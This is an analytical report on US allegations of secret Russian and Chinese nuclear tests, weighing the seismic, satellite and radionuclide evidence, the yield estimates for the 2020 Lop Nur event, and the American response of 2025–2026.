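| 13 June 2019 | DIA | Has conducted tests with nuclear yield | Dates, number, size, level of confidence |
| August 2019 | State Department | "Probably" conducted weapons-related tests, 1995–2018 | What kind of tests they were |
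| 2020 | State Department | Has conducted experiments with nuclear yield | Whether any in 2019 were supercritical |
| April 2025 | State Department | Earlier reports found supercritical tests since 1996 | Dates, number, size |
| 6 February 2026 | DiNanno | Broke its moratorium with supercritical tests | Dates, number, size |

Despite these changes, the basic American claim remains that Russia has carried out at least one experiment with a forbidden yield since the mid-1990s. This does not necessarily contradict what Gottemoeller told Congress. She spoke only of the present century, so a test in the late 1990s or after December 2015 would fit both statements. If the alleged tests took place in the period she described, American analysts must have later reinterpreted existing evidence or obtained new evidence.

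Kimball suspects that political appointees in the Trump administration reinterpreted old intelligence. Some evidence counts against this. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019), the State Department writes the compliance reports with the concurrence of the intelligence agencies. The Biden administration, which had no obvious wish to undermine the treaty, kept the finding. But its 2021 report covered the last year of Trump's first term, and a department may find it easier to repeat an old finding than to withdraw it.

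### What is publicly known about Novaya Zemlya

Ashley's one specific argument, for which he gave no details, was that the Russian facilities were set up to do more than a zero-yield experiment needs. Kimball points out that Russia and the United States both conduct subcritical experiments in underground containment structures at their old test sites. Such an experiment requires a structure that can withstand a blast of chemical explosives. If its builders allowed a reasonable margin of strength, it could probably also withstand a nuclear release of about a kilogram of TNT equivalent. A structure built for permitted experiments could therefore also be used to break the standard, and Ashley's argument would apply equally to the American tunnels in Nevada.

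Past practice gives some grounds for suspicion, since Russian officials regarded the Soviet hydronuclear experiments as laboratory work rather than tests. *Is Russia Testing Nuclear Weapons Again?*, an opinion piece in The National Interest, recounts that in January 1999 Lev Ryabev, a senior official of the atomic energy ministry, said the experiments Russia called subcritical could have a nuclear yield of about 0.1 grams. The article concludes that these experiments were really hydronuclear.

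The yield alone does not show that an experiment was supercritical. A release equivalent to 0.1 grams of TNT takes about 1.4 × 10¹³ fissions. If k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, were 0.99, about 140 billion starting fissions would be enough. An intense external pulse of neutrons could supply them while the experiment remained subcritical. Without such a pulse, the release would require a growing chain reaction, because a kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium has only about a 3 per cent chance of a spontaneous fission in any given microsecond. Ryabev's remark is therefore a reason to ask how Russia conducted its experiments, but it is not an admission that any were supercritical.

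Satellite photographs that CNN published in September 2023 showed recent construction at the Russian site, but also similar work at the Chinese and American test sites. In September 2024 the Russian site's commander, Andrei Sinitsyn, told the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that the site was ready to resume full-scale testing at any moment if the order came. Russia also uses the archipelago for other weapons work. In October 2025, according to Norway's military intelligence chief, it launched the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik from there. Such a flight test brings ships, aircraft and radiation specialists to the islands but involves no nuclear explosion.

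The construction is weak evidence of secret supercritical experiments, because Russia could also need new tunnels and buildings for subcritical experiments, or in case it decides to test openly. Preparation for open testing became a more likely purpose after President Donald Trump ordered nuclear testing in October 2025, because President Vladimir Putin then told his military to prepare options for resuming tests. His spokesman said, however, that the moratorium still stood.

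The American government has not published a photograph, air sample or seismic record that it links to a particular Russian experiment. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticises the 2020 report for offering little evidence. The State Department says in its reports that further information is classified. Some of that information may be strong, because an informant at the site or an intercepted message could reveal an experiment that no instrument would detect. Publishing either could destroy the source. But the false alarm of 1997 occurred even though the government had secret information about Novaya Zemlya.

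### Why the lack of a signal cannot clear Russia

When Ashley made his accusation, CTBTO head Lassina Zerbo said there was no sign of a Russian violation, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Believes Russia Conducting Low-Level Nuclear Tests, Official Says* (2019). His statement is evidence against a test with a yield of several hundred tons, but it has almost no bearing on whether Russia carried out a contained experiment with a yield of a few kilograms.

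Consider one with a yield of 5 kilograms. If the National Research Council's formula for small explosions held at such a tiny yield, the magnitude would be

m = 4.45 + log₁₀(5 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ −0.85.

The aftershock that seismologists detected in the Kara Sea in 1997 had a magnitude of 2.6, so its waves were nearly 3,000 times stronger than those the formula predicts for such a test. The actual signal would be weaker still, because the formula assumes a device packed tightly in rock, and a steel vessel would absorb much of the blast. A seismometer close to the tunnel might detect a signal, but most of it would come from the chemical explosive.

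Radioactive gas would be no easier to detect. The experiment would produce roughly 70 billion becquerels of xenon-133, the isotope most useful for monitoring (one becquerel is one decay per second). A one-kiloton test produces 200,000 times as much, and large medical-isotope plants have released more than 70 billion becquerels in a day. Almost none of the gas would leave an intact vessel. The State Department suggested in 2020 that vessels might sometimes break. Even then, the gas would have to escape from the tunnel and reach a monitoring station hundreds of kilometres away while still concentrated enough to measure.

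A simple formula shows how little the lack of a signal proves:

odds of a test after no signal = odds before × P(no signal if there was a test) / P(no signal if there was none).

If the network has a 90 per cent chance of detecting an explosion, the absence of a signal reduces the odds that one took place to about a tenth of what they were. The network would almost certainly detect no signal from a contained 5-kilogram experiment, so the absence of one leaves the odds practically unchanged. Zerbo's statement was accurate, but it gave people who already suspected such an experiment no reason to become less suspicious. The lack of a signal does not support the American claim either.

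### Russia's denials

Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, called Ashley's accusation "a crude provocation" and pointed out that the United States had not ratified the treaty. On 12 June 2019 Ryabkov said that Russia was fully complying with the treaty and its own moratorium.

The foreign ministry replied at greater length to the 2020 report. It said that the Americans had given no evidence and did not even know whether any of the alleged experiments had taken place in 2019, according to TASS. It added that Russia's international commitments did not oblige it to follow "US standards" on testing. Russia also made counter-accusations about the American testing programme, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Will the Trump administration’s accusations doom the nuclear test ban treaty?* reports that the ministry categorically denied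 any "non-zero-yield tests" and refused to discuss compliance with a country that had been putting off ratification for 25 years.

The ministry had a fair point about 2019, since the State Department had admitted its ignorance in print. Russia's refusal to talk is harder to defend, because it had ratified the treaty and could have demanded to see the evidence, or offered a visit to the site, without conceding anything. Its complaint about ratification also became somewhat weaker in 2023, when Russia withdrew its own ratification. Russia has continued to deny the accusations in 2026, according to *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026).

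### Would Russia gain anything?

Several independent experts doubt the accusation because they think Russia would gain too little from such tests. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, told the New York Times that he was sceptical that Russia was using low-yield tests to create new weapons. He thought that if Russia was testing at all, it was probably checking the safety and reliability of existing weapons, which he did not consider militarily significant. A 2019 press report on the Carnegie Endowment's website cites other specialists who thought that Russian warheads were robust enough to need little testing, so the benefit would not justify the political damage if Russia were caught.

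Kimball cites a 2002 study by the US National Academy of Sciences to argue that very low-yield tests are useful only for unboosted warheads with yields below 10 tons, which would do little that conventional weapons cannot. Ashley argued that going beyond zero yield gives a laboratory more confidence that its designs are viable.

Kimball's side has the better case on new boosted weapons, and the Los Alamos experiments of 1960 and 1961 support it. But the United States still thought those experiments worth conducting for weapon safety, the purpose Hecker considers most likely for Russia. A lack of military value is therefore not a strong reason to think Russia abstained. The risk of being caught is also small if the yields are a few kilograms and the vessel holds.

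### Three explanations

The best evidence that Russia knows the ban covers supercritical experiments comes from its own officials. The foreign ministry told parliament in 2000 that hydronuclear tests would contradict the treaty, and in 2020 it specifically denied conducting "non-zero-yield tests". If Russia has carried out supercritical experiments anyway, it has deliberately broken its word, but there is no public proof that any took place.

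Russia may instead have carried out experiments that it considers lawful. Morrison said in 2019 that the Russians might think they were complying if they believed the treaty allowed them some latitude. The Heritage Foundation's *Russia Likely Conducting Low-Yield Nuclear-Weapons Tests, Intel Chief Says* treats Ashley's accusation as a sign that the two countries understand the treaty differently, but a violation alone would not show that. Ashley gave better evidence when he said that Russia and China had watered down a joint statement by the five nuclear powers that would have affirmed a uniform understanding of zero yield. American attempts to discuss definitions among the five had also failed by 2020. The remark about "US standards" could also suggest a different understanding, although it may only have been a refusal to take instructions from Washington.

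The United States may also have misread its intelligence. As in 1997, satellite photographs could not distinguish a permitted subcritical experiment from a forbidden one. An intercepted Russian reference to a "yield" could mean the fraction of a gram that Ryabev mentioned. A simple mistake is less likely because American agencies repeated their finding for years, but they may have relied on the same few pieces of evidence throughout.

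Physical measurements could test the third explanation. If inspectors found enough fission products in a vessel for a yield of one kilogram, the experiment was almost certainly supercritical, since even at k = 0.99 a subcritical one would have needed over a thousand trillion starting fissions. With a yield of a tenth of a gram, inspectors could not tell whether the experiment was supercritical unless instruments had recorded whether the number of neutrons grew by itself. For past experiments, the United States could show its secret evidence to independent scientists with security clearances, as the CIA did in 1997.

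Distinguishing a deliberate violation from a different reading of the rule would take evidence of what Russian officials believed, because the experiment, and so any measurement of it, would be the same in either case. Instructions to the laboratories that set an energy limit and described experiments below it as lawful would suggest a different reading. An order to hide supercritical experiments because the treaty banned them would show a deliberate violation. The expert talks that Rusten recommends could also help if American officials asked something as specific as whether Russia considers an experiment forbidden when it becomes supercritical for a millionth of a second and releases as much energy as a gram of TNT. If Russia clearly answered yes, it could not claim a different reading if evidence of such an experiment later emerged.

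## Lop Nur and the alleged Chinese test of 22 June 2020

The United States has given far more detail about China than about Russia. On 6 February 2026 it accused China of a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Within weeks it had published the time, to the minute, and magnitude of a seismic signal it attributed to the test, and named the station that recorded it. Others used these details to check the claim and confirmed that a weak signal reached Kazakhstan from the direction of Lop Nur, China's test site in the north-western region of Xinjiang. They could not tell whether an explosion or a small earthquake caused it. China denies carrying out a test.

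### Suspicions about the site before 2026

China is known to have conducted 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Nuclear Explosion Location at the Lop Nor test site, China* covers 19 underground tests, 13 in vertical shafts and six in horizontal tunnels. According to Dengler's *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (2026), the ten tests from 1990 to 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5. Even the smallest produced waves about 140 times stronger than the 2020 signal.

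The State Department wrote in its August 2019 compliance report that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", as Liang recounts. That wording also covers subcritical experiments, which are allowed. The department did not conclude that China had broken the test ban.

The department went further in 2020. It published a summary in April, which drew an angry response from Beijing, according to Tate's *US concerned about China's activities at Lop Nur nuclear weapons test site*. The full report followed in June, and TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026) reproduces the passage on Lop Nur. The department wrote that China was possibly preparing to operate the site all year round, was using explosive containment chambers and excavating extensively. It also said that China had frequently blocked the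 flow of data from its IMS stations to the data centre in Vienna. The department said these activities together raised concerns about whether China was keeping to the zero-yield standard.

As at Novaya Zemlya, containment chambers could be used for both subcritical experiments and forbidden ones with a yield of a few kilograms, but they could not hold an explosion of hundreds of tons. They are therefore a reason to suspect China of the tiny experiments that the United States alleges in Russia, and have little bearing on the larger test China is now accused of. The interrupted data are more troubling, because a country conducting a test would want to withhold records made nearby. But the treaty was not in force, so China had no binding duty to send the data, and the published passage does not link the interruptions to activity on particular days.

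Satellite photographs show that the site has grown. The New York Times reported in December 2023, relying on imagery analysis by Renny Babiarz, that China had resumed drilling and construction there. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a study from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), lists new roads, power lines, stores for high explosives, tunnels and vertical boreholes between 2020 and 2024. In *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026), Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment also describes new equipment areas, staff housing and at least one new tunnel.

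The boreholes are the most suggestive evidence, because China used vertical shafts for most of its known underground tests. But they could be preparation for full-scale testing, and the treaty does not forbid preparation. Much of the construction also came after June 2020, in a period when Russia and the United States were building at their own test sites.

The State Department did not mention Chinese tests in its April 2025 compliance report, nor did the Pentagon in its December 2025 report on China's military, according to TWZ. American agencies may have already identified the June 2020 event as a test and kept the finding secret, or they may have reached that conclusion later.

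### The accusation

In a speech on 6 February 2026 that repeated the charge against Russia, DiNanno said China "has conducted nuclear explosive tests" and had been preparing for others with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons". He gave a date for only one test, 22 June 2020, and did not give its yield. He also said China's military had used decoupling, which weakens the seismic signal, to hide its tests "because it recognized these tests violate test ban commitments". He thus accused China of knowingly breaking the rule rather than interpreting it differently.

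His colleague Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the seismic details at the Hudson Institute on 17 February. A station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 GMT. Yeaw placed its source at Lop Nur, 720 kilometres from the station, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but "a singular explosion". In remarks carried by Jewish World Review, he repeated the claim that China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons, but declined to give the yield of the June event. He also declined to tell Brumfiel whether the government had any intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

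Yeaw was more guarded in Geneva six days later. He called the event "a probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, according to Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He added that the signals indicated a charge fired all at once, unlike a typical mine blast. But that description fits a single chemical charge as well as a nuclear device.

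### Where the signal came from

The CTBTO at first appeared to contradict the United States. On 6 February its head, Robert Floyd, said that the network had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on the day of the alleged test. On 17 February he said that it had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, considers the change unexplained and suspects that the CTBTO and Washington had been in contact between the two statements.

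The statements conflict less than they seem to, because they answered different questions. In the first, Floyd was responding to reports of tests "with yields in the hundreds of tonnes". In the second, he was answering questions about a particular minute, and he said that the data alone were not enough to assess the cause with confidence. The second statement still weakens the first, because if the CTBTO could not tell what caused the two events, it could not have ruled out a small or well-muffled explosion.

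Floyd also published coordinates for the two events: 40.65° N, 89.22° E and 41.08° N, 89.63° E. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) points out that both are more than 100 kilometres from the former test site. A similar distance helped to clear Russia of suspicion in 1997, but seismologists then had records from several stations. In this case NORSAR found the signal only at Makanchi and warned that nobody could determine the location precisely.

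Makanchi can roughly locate an event by itself because it has an array of instruments, and the order in which the waves reach them gives the direction. Both the direction and the distance are uncertain when the signal is weak.

The CTBTO's estimated locations for the two events are 59 kilometres apart, but the events could have happened in the same place if the CTBTO relied mainly on the Makanchi station. Both locations are about 870 kilometres from Makanchi, and their directions from the station differ by less than four degrees, so a direction error of that size would be enough to explain the separation. The seismologist Steven Gibbons examined the traces Yeaw had released and wrote that two signals, about ten seconds apart, came from a similar direction. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reproduces his post.

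The underground test site is also in nearly the same direction from Makanchi, but 120 to 160 kilometres closer than the CTBTO's points. The main evidence for whether the signal came from the site is therefore the delay between the compressional and shear waves. Each second of delay corresponds to about 10 kilometres of distance, so the American and CTBTO locations imply delays that differ by 12 to 16 seconds. An analyst could easily measure such a difference in a clear record, but the shear waves in this one were weak, which makes their arrival harder to time.

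According to Gibbons, the American analysts treated the later of the two signals as the first compressional wave from their event. Calculating the distance from the interval between the earlier signal and the same shear wave would give a result about 100 kilometres longer, which could account for part of the disagreement about the location.

SWP nevertheless writes that the event took place beneath the test site and that national monitoring stations also recorded it. It does not name those stations or show their records. A second good record could greatly narrow down the location, so it would be among the most useful things the American government could publish, if it has one.

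### Explosion or earthquake

NORSAR's analysis provides some support for the American claim. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they usually are in an explosion. But NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute a nuclear test, because an earthquake can produce a similar signal at a single station. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, told Brumfiel that he would not call the evidence strong or conclusive and that a natural cause was still possible.

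Dando and Yeaw agreed about the wave ratio but not about how much it proved. Dando's caution is justified because an earthquake sends out weak shear waves in some directions, and Makanchi may have been in one of them. Yeaw's comparison with past explosions also has a weakness if those were Chinese nuclear tests. The ones with published magnitudes were far larger, and near Novaya Zemlya the ratio tended to rise with an explosion's size. In the Kara Sea case, seismologists had other evidence besides the ratio.

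Earthquakes occur near Lop Nur. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) examines one of magnitude 4.8 close to the test site and reports that its waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of nuclear tests. Seismologists can therefore tell the two apart at that magnitude, but the waves of the 2020 event were about 100 times weaker, and far fewer stations could have recorded them.

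SWP considers the double signal a sign of a nuclear test and suggests that the first signal came from an explosion in an underground cavity and the second from the cavity's collapse. A collapse can produce a second signal, but the American analysts seem to have assumed that the later signal was the explosion. If they are right, the earlier signal cannot have come from the collapse, because the cavity would have collapsed after the explosion. A cavity that collapsed after 12 seconds was also probably too small or too weak to muffle the explosion fully, yet SWP's yield estimate assumes full decoupling.

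Two small earthquakes could also occur 12 seconds apart, and in 1997 a second shock was evidence for an earthquake. The two signals at Lop Nur are only weak evidence for either explanation until analysts can show which was stronger and whether both came from the same place.

### What other searches found

Before Yeaw revealed the time of the alleged test, Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, searched public seismic data for 22 June and found no sign of an explosion near the test site, according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026). Rodgers and Bermudez also found nothing at the site in several geological databases, according to their study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. Public databases usually leave out events too weak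 for several stations to detect, so these results do not contradict the record from Makanchi.

Both searches would have found a larger event that is easy to confuse with the alleged test. It had a magnitude of about 4 and occurred at 10:38 GMT the same day, 80 minutes after the alleged test. Rodgers and Bermudez place it about 200 kilometres from the test site and consider a connection unlikely. The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre used 17 stations to locate it (EMSC 2020).

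Kitov made the most thorough search for weak events. He reprocessed IMS data from 21 to 23 June for an area of roughly 750 by 780 kilometres around Lop Nur, comparing the records with the waves of 76 earlier events. He covered three days because he knew only the date in the news, not the time or time zone. He found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, that were probably too weak for the data centre's bulletin. He also found a match for the larger event already listed there, though his totals may include it.

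He attributes most of these events to mining and other industry, because they cluster in places with a history of activity and 20 of them fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. If those times are in GMT, like the data centre's, they correspond to about noon to 9 p.m. solar time in Xinjiang. That fits a working day only loosely, but it includes 09:18 GMT. Nobody has reviewed the 30 events by hand, which the data centre requires before it lists an event.

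Kitov does not say whether any of his events occurred at 09:18. His method was not well suited to finding a test, because it needs a recording of an earlier event nearby. He took his 76 templates from a bulletin that begins in 2003, seven years after China's last declared test, so they included no Chinese nuclear explosion. The search could have missed a small test in one of the tunnels even if its signal was visible at Makanchi.

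### Estimating the yield

To turn the magnitude into a yield, one has to assume that an explosion caused the signal. The National Research Council's formula for very small explosions in hard rock, m = 4.45 + log₁₀ Y, then gives

Y = 10^(2.75 − 4.45) ≈ 0.020 kilotons,

or 20 tons, for a device packed tightly in rock. Another common formula, m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, gives

Y = 10^((2.75 − 4.45)/0.75) ≈ 0.0054 kilotons,

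or about 5 tons. Published estimates fall in the same range. NORSAR's is 3 to 15 tons, according to Osugi, and SWP attributes a figure of 10 tons to the State Department. Dando spoke to Brumfiel of perhaps tens of tons.

The two formulas agree at one kiloton and diverge below it. The factor of 0.75 comes from much larger explosions, such as the 96 Soviet explosions near Semipalatinsk whose yields Ringdal and Marshall (1989) estimated from magnitudes and other seismic measurements. At that size, magnitude rises more slowly with yield because the strongest waves shift to frequencies below those that seismologists use to measure magnitude. For very small explosions, the signal should be roughly proportional to the yield, so the council's formula has the better physical basis. But nobody has checked either formula against nuclear tests of a few tons at Lop Nur, because no such tests are known.

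The magnitude may also be wrong. Sykes corrected the magnitude of the Kara Sea event from 3.9 to 3.25. Correcting an error of the same size here would reduce the council's estimate from 20 tons to between 4 and 5.

If China used decoupling, the actual yield was larger than an estimate that assumes full coupling. A decoupling factor of 20 lowers the magnitude by log₁₀ 20, or 1.3, so one must add 1.3 to the measured magnitude before calculating the yield. The result depends heavily on the kind of cavity.

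| Kind of explosion | Signal weakened by a factor of | Yield by the council's formula | Yield by the 0.75 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device packed in rock | 1 | 20 tons | 5 tons |
| Long, tunnel-shaped cavity | 5 to 10 | 100 to 200 tons | 50 to 120 tons |
| Cavity in hard rock, cautious estimate | 10 to 20 | 200 to 400 tons | 120 to 290 tons |
| Cavity in hard rock, as in chemical tests | 20 to 40 | 400 to 800 tons | 290 to 740 tons |

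The figures for tunnel-shaped cavities rest on chemical explosions that Kitov cites, and the others on the council's review.

Some accounts apply the decoupling factor to the yield instead of the signal. Liang describes decoupling as a reduction in the observed yield, and SWP multiplies 10 tons by 20 to 40 to reach 200 to 400 tons. With the council's formula this makes no difference, because signal and yield are proportional. With the 0.75 formula, multiplying 5.4 tons by 20 to 40 gives about 110 to 220 tons, while applying the factor to the signal gives 290 to 740 tons. Estimates of the "decoupled yield" therefore depend on both the formula and the definition of the factor.

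SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because lawful weapons experiments are much less powerful. This reasoning is circular. Taken at face value, the seismic record indicates an explosion of 5 to 20 tons by most accounts. The higher figure requires assuming that somebody hid the explosion in a cavity, and the main reason to assume that is the belief that it was a nuclear test.

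### The cavity and the satellite images

According to Liang, China carried out its underground tests at Lop Nur in granite and other hard rock, away from the dried-up salt lake of the same name. Its atmospheric tests took place near the lake. Rodgers and Bermudez write that Lop Nur "is built into a salt lake" and is therefore geologically suited to decoupling. But a salty lake bed is not enough for a large cavity, and the test site has no thick salt, so the decoupling factor of about 70 from the Sterling test does not apply to the Chinese tunnels.

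In hard rock, China would have had to dig the cavity. The council gives a cavity radius of 25 metres for one kiloton in salt, and Kitov gives about 20 metres. Scaling these figures down to 400 tons gives a cavity of 13,000 to 26,000 cubic metres, between 29 and 37 metres across. China builds large tunnels and hydroelectric stations, so it could dig a cavity that size, but the work would produce tens of thousands of tons of broken rock. Photographs from before June 2020 could show whether spoil heaps grew by that much, although heaps from ordinary tunnelling would look the same.

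Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020, the second taken three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, including at Tunnel 5, where other analysts have noted much activity since 2020. They caution that China could have tested elsewhere at the large site, or in this area without leaving a mark visible from above.

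A test could have taken place without showing in the images. A decoupled explosion of a few hundred tons deep in a mountain would not normally leave a crater, and China could have finished digging the cavity before March. The images are some evidence against a hurried operation with many vehicles on the surface in those three months, but they are nearly as likely if a well-hidden test took place as if none did.

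Radioactive gas would be better evidence, but Osugi points out that nobody has announced finding any. A decoupled 400-ton explosion would produce two-fifths as much xenon as a one-kiloton test and would be prone to leak it. The lack of a reported detection is therefore modest evidence against a test of that size, but little evidence against a 5-ton test, which would produce one-eightieth as much xenon.

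### China's denial

The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusation "outright lies" in a statement to the news agency AFP. On 11 February its spokesman, Lin Jian, called it "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. He urged the United States to recommit to the testing moratorium. Ambassador Shen Jian told the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February that China had always kept to its moratorium and had never violated the treaty, according to the Associated Press.

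If the explosion had a yield of hundreds of tons, China could not defend it by claiming to read the treaty differently, because it had publicly accepted a ban with no yield threshold in 1996. Lewis suggests that China and Russia may believe small chain reactions are permitted, but that belief could at most explain an experiment with a yield of a few kilograms, which would be much too weak to produce the signal at Makanchi.

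Chinese officials have not offered an alternative explanation of the signal or released records from stations closer to its source. SWP argues that continued silence would be strong grounds for concluding that China carried out a nuclear test, but this gives silence too much weight, because China is secretive about its nuclear programme in general. According to Yeaw, China refused in talks to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States permits near its Nevada site. SWP also reports that China and Russia declined an invitation from the Biden administration to send observers to Nevada. China might well refuse to publish its data whether or not it had tested, although its refusal leaves the suspicion unanswered.

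### Which explanation fits best

An ordinary subcritical experiment is an unlikely explanation. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), suggests that American analysts may have mistaken one for a nuclear test. But the fission energy in an American subcritical experiment is equivalent to about 0.1 milligrams of TNT, according to SWP, and almost all of the blast comes from chemical explosives. Producing this signal would have taken several tons of those explosives, far more than a containment vessel for such experiments normally holds.

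PISM's other suggestion, a large conventional explosion, fits the seismic record better. China could have set off several tons of chemical explosive to calibrate seismometers or study decoupling. Rodgers and Bermudez report that the United States set off similar chemical explosions in Nevada between 2021 and 2023 to improve its ability to detect hidden tests. The treaty would permit such an explosion, and even if it were in force, its voluntary notification measures would cover only chemical explosions of 300 tons or more. A mine blast fired all at once is also possible, especially if the CTBTO's locations are more accurate than the American one.

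A nuclear test would fit the seismic record equally well, whether it was an explosion of 5 to 20 tons packed in rock or a larger one in a cavity. Rodgers and Bermudez raise the possibility that a safety test accidentally produced a nuclear yield. Such an accident could explain an isolated event of a few tons, but not a large cavity prepared in advance, which would suggest that the experimenters expected a substantial yield. The public evidence does not make a nuclear explosion more likely than a chemical one of the same apparent size, and a small earthquake also remains possible.

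The American case could be much stronger if the government had first learned the time of the test from another source, such as an informant or an intercepted message, and only then looked for a signal. A signal at that minute would be hard to dismiss as coincidence. Kitov's 30 events in three days amount to one every 2.4 hours across a very large area, so the chance that an unrelated event would fall in a particular minute is about 1 in 144. The chance that it would also be near the test site is smaller still.

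If analysts instead searched the seismic records for anything that looked like an explosion, the signal would be much weaker evidence of a test. At the rate Kitov found, the area has more than 3,600 weak events a year. If only one in a hundred resembled an explosion at a single station, analysts would find about 36 such events every year even without any nuclear tests. Yeaw refused to say whether he had other intelligence, so outsiders cannot tell which of these situations applies.

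## The American response: testing "on an equal basis"

The United States had been accusing Russia of small forbidden tests for six years when President Donald Trump announced a response. On 30 October 2025 (29 October in Washington), he wrote that he had told the Department of War (the Pentagon) "to start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". The last American nuclear explosion had been in September 1992. Daryl Kimball said in a September 2026 speech, published by the Arms Control Association as *The CTBT at 30* (2026), that the administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing. He believed that the White House was still exploring how to do so.

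### What Trump ordered

Trump gave other countries' "testing programs" as his reason, but did not say what those countries were testing. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, a podcast recorded within days of the order, point out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, explodes nuclear devices. The armed forces test missiles and other means of delivering warheads, and Russia had just announced tests of two of these, the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon underwater drone. Trump may have wanted to match those tests, but the United States already tests its missiles regularly, so in that case the order would have changed little.

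Trump's officials gave different explanations. Vice President JD Vance said that a country sometimes has to test its arsenal to make sure it works, but added that the American arsenal does. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, said on 31 October that "resuming testing" was a responsible way to maintain a credible deterrent. Two days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told Fox News that the planned tests would check the other parts of a weapon. "These are not nuclear explosions," he said, according to Losey (2025), in *Experts*. He called them "non-critical explosions".

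Wright's account deserved more weight at the time, because his department would have to carry out any nuclear explosion. But Hegseth's "resuming" is hard to reconcile with Wright's account. The United States had never stopped testing missiles or conducting subcritical experiments, so nuclear explosions were the only kind of test it could resume.

In February 2026 the administration moved closer to Hegseth's version. On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw of the State Department gave the seismic details of the alleged Chinese test and said that the United States would "return to testing". He ruled out a return to megaton-yield explosions in the atmosphere. He said that an equal basis "presumes a response to a prior standard", and that China and Russia had set that standard. AFP's *Russia says new US nuclear tests could spur dangerous 'domino effect'* (2026) reports that he gave no date and left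 the decision to Trump.

In explaining the order, Yeaw linked it to the accusations but did not say how large an American test might be. The United States has published no yield for the alleged Russian tests. Yeaw put the alleged Chinese test of 2020 at 10 tons, and American officials say China has planned others of hundreds of tons. An American laboratory matching these claims could justify almost anything from an experiment in a steel vessel to an explosion of several hundred tons.

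The alleged tests were also secret, which makes them awkward to match. An American test that stayed secret would send no message to Moscow or Beijing. Such secrecy is possible, since Los Alamos kept its hydronuclear experiments of 1960 and 1961 from the public for about 15 years, but Trump's announcement has made it less likely to last. If Washington instead announced a supercritical test, it would be the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to admit to one since 1996, and Russia and China would still deny the tests it was meant to match.

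### What the United States has done since

The clearest sign of preparation is an internal planning document from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads. In the document, which dates from February 2026 and is cited by Kimball, the agency plans to carry out the president's directive on "the testing of the U.S. nuclear deterrent" before the end of 2028. The phrase is as vague as the president's order, and the agency could satisfy it with more subcritical experiments. But the agency conducts those regularly and would hardly need a deadline nearly three years away, so the date fits a nuclear explosion somewhat better.

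The same agency and US Strategic Command, which would fire the weapons in a war, have both reaffirmed that they see no technical reason to resume explosive tests. Kimball concludes that the order is about political retribution. A government can also prepare for a test to have the option or to pressure others, and the public evidence is not enough to tell these motives apart.

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a chemical explosion under the Nevada test site. NNSA (2026) described it as an experiment to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. Brandon Williams, the head of the agency, had said beforehand that the United States wanted to be able to tell for itself whether its adversaries were conducting tests that do not comply with the CTBT. Chernenko warns that if the American network, which is separate from the treaty's own, picks up something suspicious, Washington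 could announce that its opponents tested first, and nobody could inspect the site. That could happen, but better instruments could equally clear a suspect, as they did after the Kara Sea event of 1997. Much depends on whether the United States publishes the data.

American diplomats have also become less supportive of the treaty itself. Trump's first administration said that it would not seek ratification. President Joe Biden's formally reversed that position, with no practical result. In 2025 the United States cast the only vote against the UN resolution on the test ban. Its delegation explained that several paragraphs were "inconsistent with US policy or are undergoing policy review", according to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira. The resolution called on states to ratify, which Washington did not intend to do, so the vote was not a declaration that it would test. Yet the vote isolated the United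 States at the UN, where most countries endorsed the ban, even though it wanted to hold China and Russia to that ban.

### Russia's promise to respond in kind

President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would carry out a full-scale nuclear test if the United States did. Chernenko reports that the Russian defence ministry and Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, have instructions to get the Novaya Zemlya site ready in case it is needed. Russia presents this as adherence to the treaty, and Putin says it will keep to its obligations until another country tests.

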